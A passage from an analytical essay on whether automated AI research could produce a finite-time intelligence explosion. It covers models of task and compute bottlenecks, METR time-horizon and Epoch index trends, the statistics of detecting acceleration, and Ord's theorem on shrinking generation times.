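Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model around this objection in which AI research consists of many tasks and AI can do only some of them. Better software increases both capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. If A is the level of software, the share of tasks left to people is A^(−μ), which shrinks as software improves but never reaches zero. Efficiency is proportional to A^η.

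The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.61 in the calibration. Even unlimited AI labour can then raise research output only up to a ceiling:

(number of human researchers) × (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1−σ))

With a tenth of the tasks left to people, the ceiling is about 370 times what the human researchers could produce alone. With a hundredth left, it is about 130,000 times. A hard task that stays hard therefore stops the acceleration, but a shrinking set of hard tasks keeps raising the ceiling. Tadepalli finds that growth reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if both of these are above 1:

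- efficiency returns, λη/β
- capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When η = 1, the first is the same as r in Chan and colleagues. If efficiency improves too slowly, the fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, leaving less computing power for each. If capability improves too slowly, AI labour is abundant but held up by the tasks that people still have to do.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) from the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and efficiency returns of 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent. These results are evidence against the claim that hard tasks must prevent singular growth. But the capability estimate assumes that AI will keep taking over the remaining tasks at a steady rate, and a few tasks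 that need judgement or taste could break that pattern.

Software itself can have a similar bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that both use computing power, where AI can improve only one. If the two start out using equal amounts, cutting the first one's use to zero only halves the total. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI could improve the second process too.

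### Experiments need computing power

Tadepalli's model counts the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not the computing power needed for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, leaving 10 per cent for final training runs. If the number of chips stays the same, a million extra AI researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

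In Ho and Whitfill's example, research effort depends on computing power to the power 2/3 and labour to the power 1/3, in line with their estimate of how spending divides between the two. Doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips would then raise research effort by only 26 per cent. The quantity that has to exceed 1 would become r/3, which lowers the central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.63, well below the threshold.

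A stronger version of the objection is that the speed-up has a fixed limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which computing power and labour are harder to substitute for each other. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster at today's level of computing power. This rules out a singularity, because with research effort capped, progress slows as ideas get harder to find. But at 30 times today's pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days, so the growth could still count as an intelligence explosion while it lasted.

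The reply is that better software also reduces the compute that each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs double, so r no longer needs to be divided by three. This works only if researchers can learn from small experiments what will succeed in the largest training runs. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of those runs, it grows along with them, and the number of experiments the chips can run stays the same.

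*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this question using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. According to Ho and Whitfill, the result depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If they need not, labour can easily replace computing power. If they must, labour and computing power are strong complements, and computing power is a severe bottleneck. The data could not show which assumption is right.

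Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research could improve those methods. Automated researchers would have good reason to work on this. The computing-power objection is still harder to answer than the one about hard tasks, because better AI makes hard tasks less of an obstacle but might not reduce the need for large experiments. Long training runs are a separate problem, because extra researchers cannot make a run finish sooner.

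### Progress measured while computing power was growing

The estimates of r come from years when AI companies were rapidly adding chips, but the model applies them to a world where the number of chips is roughly fixed. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on having more chips. The Transformer, for example, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias estimates of r upwards.

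Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. Let T be the computing power used for training and A the quality of the algorithms, and suppose capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. While T is growing, better algorithms seem to raise capability in the usual way. If T stops growing, capability can't exceed T², however good the algorithms become. Someone who estimated r while T was growing would predict an explosion, but progress would stop at that limit.

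Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as further training and better ways of using tools. Automated researchers might also find methods that rely less on computing power. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say whether they outweigh the bias from growing computing power. That bias is more worrying, because computing power would not be growing in an explosion driven by software alone.

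### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

AI already helps with AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether current systems help enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, this product has to exceed 1:

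(return to research) × (research gain per index point) × (index points per e-fold improvement in software)

Software efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. An e-fold improvement in software (a factor of about 2.72) adds about 6.5 points, so each point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is too high, and that research as a whole has sped up less than engineers' work. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining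 but is getting stronger.

The 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and recent points may have added more. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. The estimate of threefold software progress a year dates from 2024 and covers only the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements together. If research inputs still tripled, that figure would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return is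 lower and the threshold higher.

Tadepalli's result depends heavily on the same unknown. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and this rate accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

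## Does measured AI progress show growth of this kind?

AI has improved faster on the main public measures since 2024 than it did before, so a single exponential fits the data poorly. But a one-time change from a slower exponential to a faster one fits about as well as a curve with a finite-time singularity, and we can't yet tell from the measurements which is right.

### How long are the tasks that AI can complete?

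The best-known data series on AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and compares the results with how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
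| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR (2026) published in January. A correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20 per cent. In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Super-exponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single increase in the growth rate around the start of 2024.

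If growth were hyperbolic, the doubling time would keep falling towards zero, but later estimates don't show that. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's figure is roughly four months. These estimates use different methods from the 89-day figure, so they don't show a slowdown either.

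The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the AI systems were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Doubling an AI system's time horizon doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

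Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scale exaggerates their progress in those years. The horizon doubled about every 174 days over that period, then about every 97 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. The easy stretch can't explain the later growth, because the tasks were already past it. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, but Fithian's result makes the recent acceleration seem more likely to be real.

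Mythos Preview reached the limit of the test. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Once a model completes nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures, and removing one of them can add hours to the estimate. Results near the test's limit can therefore give a false impression of acceleration.

In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement.

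A separate series, which measures the tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning first, has risen faster than forecast. Its makers had predicted horizons of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimate that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. Progress was clearly faster than their trend, but Astra came close to the ceiling of their test.

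### Epoch's index and the pace at Anthropic

Growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up once, in 2024, and has been nearly linear since. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. It rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, so the faster pace has continued without increasing much.

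METR found more acceleration inside Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining internal data and the results of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

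This is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than a bend in a public benchmark's trend, because it connects faster progress to the feedback loop that is supposed to cause it. But outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports two caveats from METR, that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually low.

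The size of the acceleration also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives acceleration factors of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

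Even an exact figure for the acceleration would leave the future open. Suppose that the index measures the logarithm of some underlying capability, and that this capability follows a hyperbola. The average pace over any period is then proportional to

ln((t* − start)/(t* − end)) / (end − start)

where t* is the date of the singularity. Comparing the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 with the pace over the following year is enough to calculate t*, without knowing the growth exponent.

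| Recent pace compared with earlier pace | Singularity, if growth is hyperbolic |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2039 |
| 1.4 times | mid-2029 |
| 1.5 times | late 2028 |
| 1.9 times | autumn 2027 |
| 2.8 times | early 2027 |

A single switch from slower to faster exponential growth would produce the same two averages without a singularity. The table has singularity dates because hyperbolic growth was assumed, and the data affect only when those dates fall.

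### Forecasts with a singularity built in

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, drew on a forecast with the same property. The forecast included an exponential version and a super-exponential one. In the super-exponential version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes d months, the total for infinitely many doublings is

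d(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10d

If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This is true whether the horizon starts at one second or one year, because the total depends only on the doubling times. Assuming any fixed percentage reduction guarantees a singularity, regardless of the data.

It would also take a long time to detect a wrong choice of curve from the data. After a year, a horizon that doubles every four months has grown 8-fold. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon has grown about 10.5-fold. That is about 31 per cent higher, a smaller gap than the 55 per cent by which GPT-5's estimate rose when METR changed its tasks. After 30 months, the two horizons have grown about 180-fold and 9,000-fold.

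One reason to choose such a curve is that an AI system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever built, an exponential must eventually be the wrong curve for the horizon. This supports some kind of super-exponential growth, but not any particular date or any particular rate at which the doubling time shrinks.

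The group's later AI Futures models make the horizon depend on effective compute instead of directly on calendar time. An adjustable factor determines whether each doubling of the horizon needs a larger or smaller increase in effective compute than the last. If each increase, measured in orders of magnitude, is smaller than the last by a fixed fraction, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. The models treat AI's contribution to research separately, as a change in how quickly effective compute grows. The earlier curve merged these two effects. The adjustable factor still has to come largely from judgement.

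The super-exponential curve in *AI 2027* was very probably too high for 2025. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the curve reached a time horizon of four hours at 80 per cent success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes that November, but at 50 per cent success. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was less than a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, and a similar ratio would put Claude Opus 4.5 well below four hours at 80 per cent success.

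Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares the forecasts with OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer can mark them. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the doubled pace at Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The scenario may have overestimated how long a task AI could handle and underestimated how much AI would help with research.

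The faster growth may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The explanation is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Companies could multiply their spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it takes up a sizeable share, that spending can't grow much faster than total computing power. A one-off boost like this would bend the curve upwards for a few years without any feedback loop.

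### When only the measure goes to infinity

A time horizon, like the mean time between failures, can become infinite without anything else becoming infinite. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task, it completes half of all tasks that are about 13.5 hours long, so its time horizon is 13.5 hours. Cutting the chance to 1 per cent raises the horizon to 69 hours, and cutting it to 0.1 per cent raises it to 693. At zero the horizon is infinite, though hourly reliability has only risen from 95 to 100 per cent.

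Ord notes that a system with an infinite horizon on METR's tasks might still be poor at learning from experience or from few examples, or at having original ideas. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

As a measure of intelligence, effective compute has a similar weakness. Ord points out that unlimited effective compute might not help much where there is no clear way to rate an answer, because recent progress has depended on training with answers that a computer can check. METR's November results give this some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

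The choice of scale can also change the apparent shape of growth. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the rating system for chess players. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same progress can equally be described as roughly exponential growth in those odds.

Epoch's index works in much the same way. Cunningham and colleagues based their threshold on an estimate that an e-fold improvement in software adds about 6.5 points. If an e-fold increase in computing power adds the same amount, 15 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing about tenfold a year. A straight line on the index therefore represents exponential growth in effective compute.

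A logarithm can't remove a true singularity, because if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. The natural logarithm of the hyperbola A = 1/(1 − t) is only 2.3 at time 0.9, 4.6 at time 0.99 and 6.9 at time 0.999, but it still becomes infinite at time 1. On a logarithmic index, hyperbolic growth would appear as a curve that keeps getting steeper. Halfway to the singularity it would be twice as steep as at the start, and after nine tenths of the time it would be ten times as steep.

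Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other, though one may grow super-exponentially while the other does not. A percentage score is not similar to a time horizon, because the score cannot exceed 100 while the horizon can grow without bound.

Even with a better measure, finite data could not confirm or exclude a singularity without an assumption about the growth formula, because the blow-up condition depends on growth all the way to infinity. Ord still counts a measured growth exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. He would also look at how the exponent is changing and how far the time for one round of improvement can fall.

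### How soon could an observer detect acceleration?

The question is easier to answer if a growth formula is assumed, and Li and colleagues calculate how much data the answer would then require. In their model, improvements arrive at random times and each multiplies software quality by 1 + h. An observer has to determine whether improvements keep arriving at a constant average rate, which gives steady exponential growth, or whether each improvement raises the arrival rate by a factor of (1 + h)^ε, which leads to a singularity.

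Suppose that each improvement is worth 10 per cent and ε is 0.39. Each one then raises the arrival rate by about 3.8 per cent, far too little to notice in a single random gap. But the increases accumulate. After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate has risen by kℓ, where ℓ = ε ln(1 + h), and the next gap provides evidence roughly in proportion to the square of that, (kℓ)². Adding up the evidence from n gaps gives a total proportional to ℓ²n³. Reaching a fixed standard of proof therefore takes a number of improvements proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). For small improvements, Li and colleagues find

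n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of error either way. With ℓ = 0.39 × ln 1.1 = 0.0372, the first factor is 3.19 and the second is 8.98, so the observer needs about 29 improvements. An exact calculation gives 30.

By then software is about 17 times better and improvements are arriving three times as fast. With the same starting growth rate as before, a doubling time of 4.5 months, the thirtieth improvement comes after 11.4 months on average and the singularity after 17.0. Two thirds of the time has gone. The answer varies greatly with the size of the improvements:

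| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left | 90 per cent range for time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

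An observer can detect the trend early if progress comes in many small improvements, because averaging over the gaps between them reduces the effect of randomness. If progress comes in a few large jumps, the observer can't be confident until the explosion is nearly over.

Real observers would do worse, because the test assumes that they see every improvement as it arrives and know both the starting rate and the exact acceleration to look for. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that observers who don't know the starting rate would need about 1.59 times as many improvements. In the 10 per cent example that is roughly 46 improvements, which is more than four fifths of the way to the singularity. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no test with a fixed number of improvements works reliably.

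The test also allows for only two possibilities. Growth that accelerates without heading for a singularity, such as Ord's dA/dt = A log A, could easily trigger the alarm. An alarm would therefore be good evidence that progress was speeding up, but much weaker evidence that it was heading for a singularity.

As the date approaches, the uncertainty in forecasting it shrinks only in proportion to the time left, even for someone who knows ε and every other constant exactly. This is because the process remaining after each improvement is a faster copy of the whole, with the same relative randomness. For improvements of 10 per cent, the standard deviation is always 13.6 per cent of the expected time remaining, or about four days when one month remains. For improvements that double software quality, it is 36.7 per cent, or about eleven days.

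Li and colleagues calculate how early work on a safety measure must start if it takes twelve months to put in place and each improvement is a doubling. To have a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the singularity, the work must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Their model starts at 4.5 months, so even work begun at that point would have less than a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time.

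## What happens to the singularity when each round of improvement takes time?

In the hyperbolic equation, an improvement to AI software speeds up research the instant it exists. Real improvements come in rounds. A developer has to test an idea, train a new model and put that model to work before the next round of research can go faster. The generation time is how long one full round takes, however large the gain from it. When progress comes in rounds, it can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

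### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985, which Ord retells. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose AI systems take over the research that keeps the doublings coming. When computers double in speed, the AI researchers running on them also double in speed, and they need only half as long to produce the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the total is

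2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and computing speed is infinite after four years. The gain is the same in every round. All of the acceleration comes from the rounds getting shorter.

Hans Moravec, another computer scientist, later found that much smaller gains are enough for a singularity. If the nth generation of machines is only n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years, so there is still a singularity. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The first 12,000 rounds or so take 20 years, and every further two years multiplies the number of completed rounds by about 2.7, so computing speed grows exponentially but stays finite.

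The threshold for a singularity lies between these two cases, because a singularity requires the speed of the nth generation to grow faster than the product n log n log(log n)…, however many logarithms it includes. The same product, with A in place of n, separated singular growth from growth that was only super-exponential in the equation dA/dt = f(A).

Solomonoff's example leaves out a great deal, including the fact that chip progress has needed more and more researchers and money, and the time factories take to produce a new kind of chip. For the thirteenth doubling on his schedule, the AI researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in a little over four hours.

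### Growth that comes in rounds

To see what rounds do to growth, Ord replaces the differential equation with a rule for getting from one round to the next:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Here A_n is the size after n rounds, and f(A_n) is the gain from the next round. If every round takes the same amount of time, no choice of f produces a singularity, because only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds vary in length but never get shorter than some positive minimum.

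If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the solution to the differential equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity at time 1. If A instead grows in rounds that each last one unit of time and add A², it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is roughly double exponential growth. The table also includes a version with ten rounds per unit of time, each adding 0.1A².

| Time | Continuous | Rounds of 0.1 | Rounds of 1 |
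|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | no solution | 16,250 | 2 |
| 2 | no solution | about 10^104 | 6 |

In both versions with rounds, A stays finite at all times, but it can still grow very quickly. With rounds of 0.1, it passes 10^100 by time 2, so something other than the length of the rounds would have to stop its growth.

When rounds are very short, the delay between them can be ignored for most purposes. For example, when a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a continuous model describes the howl well enough. A round of AI development can last months or years, so the delay may matter much more.

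### Ord's theorem

Ord then lets each round have its own length. Write T_n for the generation time of the nth round. His theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … have a finite sum
- the gains from the rounds add up without bound

The proof needs only counting:

1. Suppose the generation times have an infinite sum. Pick any date. The running total of the T_n eventually passes it, so only finitely many rounds finish beforehand.
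2. Finitely many finite gains add up to a finite amount. A is therefore finite on that date, and the same argument works for every other date.
3. Now suppose the generation times have a finite sum, t*, but the gains never add up to more than some bound. Infinitely many rounds finish by t*, but A never rises above its starting size plus that bound.
4. Finally, suppose both conditions hold. Pick any height. Because the gains add up without bound, A passes that height after some finite number of rounds. Those rounds finish before t*, since the rounds after them also take time. A therefore passes every height before t*, which is what a singularity means.

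A singularity requires both conditions, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and the fourth round takes it to a number with 620 digits. But there is no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, and so do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.

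In the second example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to A. The times have a finite sum, about 100.6. The gains follow the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, as just shown. A therefore reaches infinity at about time 100.6, although it has gained only 14.4 after a million rounds.

Anyone who wanted a powerful machine would choose the process without the singularity. The two schedules of rounds are also very hard to tell apart. A million rounds take 14.4 units of time on the first and 13.5 on the second, and the difference that determines whether A can reach infinity is almost entirely in later rounds.

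The theorem assumes that each round adds a finite amount. A measure such as the time horizon could violate that assumption by jumping to infinity in a single round if that round removed a model's last source of error.

### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

Forecasters usually track doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the gain from it:

doubling time = T_n / log₂(A_n/A_(n−1))

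A loop that doubles A in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds. Doubling time makes different loops easy to compare, but it hides how long each round takes, which determines whether a singularity is possible.

Suppose that every round takes 30 days and A again goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on. There is no singularity, because the generation time stays at 30 days, even though the doubling time shrinks toward zero as it would before a singularity. The doubling times for the first five rounds are 30, 19, 11, 5.5 and 2.8 days, roughly halving each time.

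In Sornette and Cauwels's example of a growing population, by contrast, the doubling time halved with every doubling, so the halvings came faster and faster and the total time was finite. Here each round takes a month, and the doubling time halves only at the end of a round, even if a later round contains as many as twenty doublings.

In the super-exponential curve behind *AI 2027*, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, so the curve reaches infinity in finite time. For that infinity to be more than an artifact of the measure, the rounds of improvement would have to become arbitrarily short as well as more productive.

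### A fixed delay

Li and colleagues reach a similar result without dividing progress into rounds. They start from Chan and colleagues' research equation and add a delay, D, between the moment when software improves and the moment when the improvement adds to research labour:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) (kA(t − D))^λ

The AI researchers at work today run on the software of D ago. But they are trying to improve on today's software, so the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on A(t). The proof that A stays finite is short:

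1. Put B = A^β. The equation becomes dB/dt = C B(t − D)^r, where C is a constant and r = λ/β, the returns to research effort.
2. During the first period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on software from before the start. That is finite, so B rises by a finite amount.
3. During the second period, the right-hand side depends only on the values of B in the first, so B again rises by a finite amount.
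4. The same step works for every later period. B is finite on every date, however large r is, and so is A.

If r is above 1, growth eventually becomes double exponential, and log A grows by a factor of r in each period of length D. For r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, Li and colleagues find that log A doubles about every 6.37 months in the long run. At that rate, software that had become a thousand times better would be a million times better about six months later and a trillion times better about six months after that.

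Growth takes a while to reach that pace. The next table shows the results of their equation with the starting growth rate used earlier, a doubling time of 4.5 months, and assumes that software quality was constant for the three months before the start. The last column shows a plain exponential for comparison.

| Months | No delay | Three-month delay | Doubling every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
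| 12 | 26 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 16.65 | infinite | 10 | 13 |
| 24 | no solution | 52 | 40 |
| 36 | no solution | 4,800 | 256 |

With a three-month delay, software quality has improved only tenfold by the date when it would otherwise have become infinite. It stays below the plain exponential until about month 21. The delay therefore matters long before physical limits could, and models without a delay probably give dates that are too early.

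The proof assumes that a fixed delay applies to all of the AI labour, so it does not cover a second channel through which better software helps research immediately. Ord also points out that a delay can shrink as software improves, and that the singularity comes back if the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Whether real delays can do that depends on how AI companies work.

### How short can a round become?

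The loops that could improve AI run at very different speeds. In Ord's examples, it can take an AI agent seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions. Designing a better way to train a model takes months. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades.

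A fast loop cannot produce a singularity if its gains run out. Suppose a model's first rewrite of its scaffold raises its score by 10 points and each later rewrite adds half as much as the one before. The total gain can never exceed 20 points, even if the rewrites take no time. This process fails the second condition of the theorem. Ord expects real scaffolds to behave similarly, because the model inside does not change. To keep improving, the fast loop needs a better model, which a slower loop has to produce.

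For software, the main delay is the training run, which Chan and colleagues report can take three months or more. If every round of improvement needed a new run of that length, a developer could complete at most four rounds a year, however capable its AI researchers were. Hardware takes longer because better chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, and the pace of a hardware loop would depend on how quickly factories could build more factories. Chan and colleagues focus on software partly because a developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately.

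More chips do not necessarily shorten a training run, because training is partly a chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the serial depth of an experiment. Extra chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. How quickly a chip's parts can switch and exchange signals ultimately limits its speed.

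A developer also can't skip the chain by trying every possible model at once. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, imagines a model with 10 trillion adjustable numbers, each either 0 or 1. It has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Just storing them all with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

### How many researchers can work at once?

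Research can be slow even when no single experiment is slow. Trammell gives the example of trying to double the speed at which a factory makes robots. No number of engineers could do this in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

The usual research equation leaves out the time each round of improvement takes. Its exponent λ allows for some waste when more people join, but λ is constant, so each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether from ten to twenty people or from a billion to two billion. Under this equation, a large enough workforce could achieve any amount of progress in ten minutes. Chan and colleagues concede that economists have tested such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year, so the equations may fail for enormous workforces.

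Trammell adds "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. A simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate many AI agents on one project, also count. Effective research input is then the number of researchers available or the number that current technology can use, whichever is smaller.

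The outcome depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of researchers, the usual results still hold. If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers grows but faster than the technology they work on, Trammell finds that an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

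Suppose that the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once is proportional to A^p. In Chan and colleagues' equation, the growth exponent becomes 1 + pλ − β once this limit takes hold, and a singularity requires p to be above β/λ, or 1/r. For r = 1.39, p must be above 0.72, which means that software that is 100 times better would have to let at least 28 times as many researchers work usefully at once. An r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict a singularity, although an r below 1 would still rule one out.

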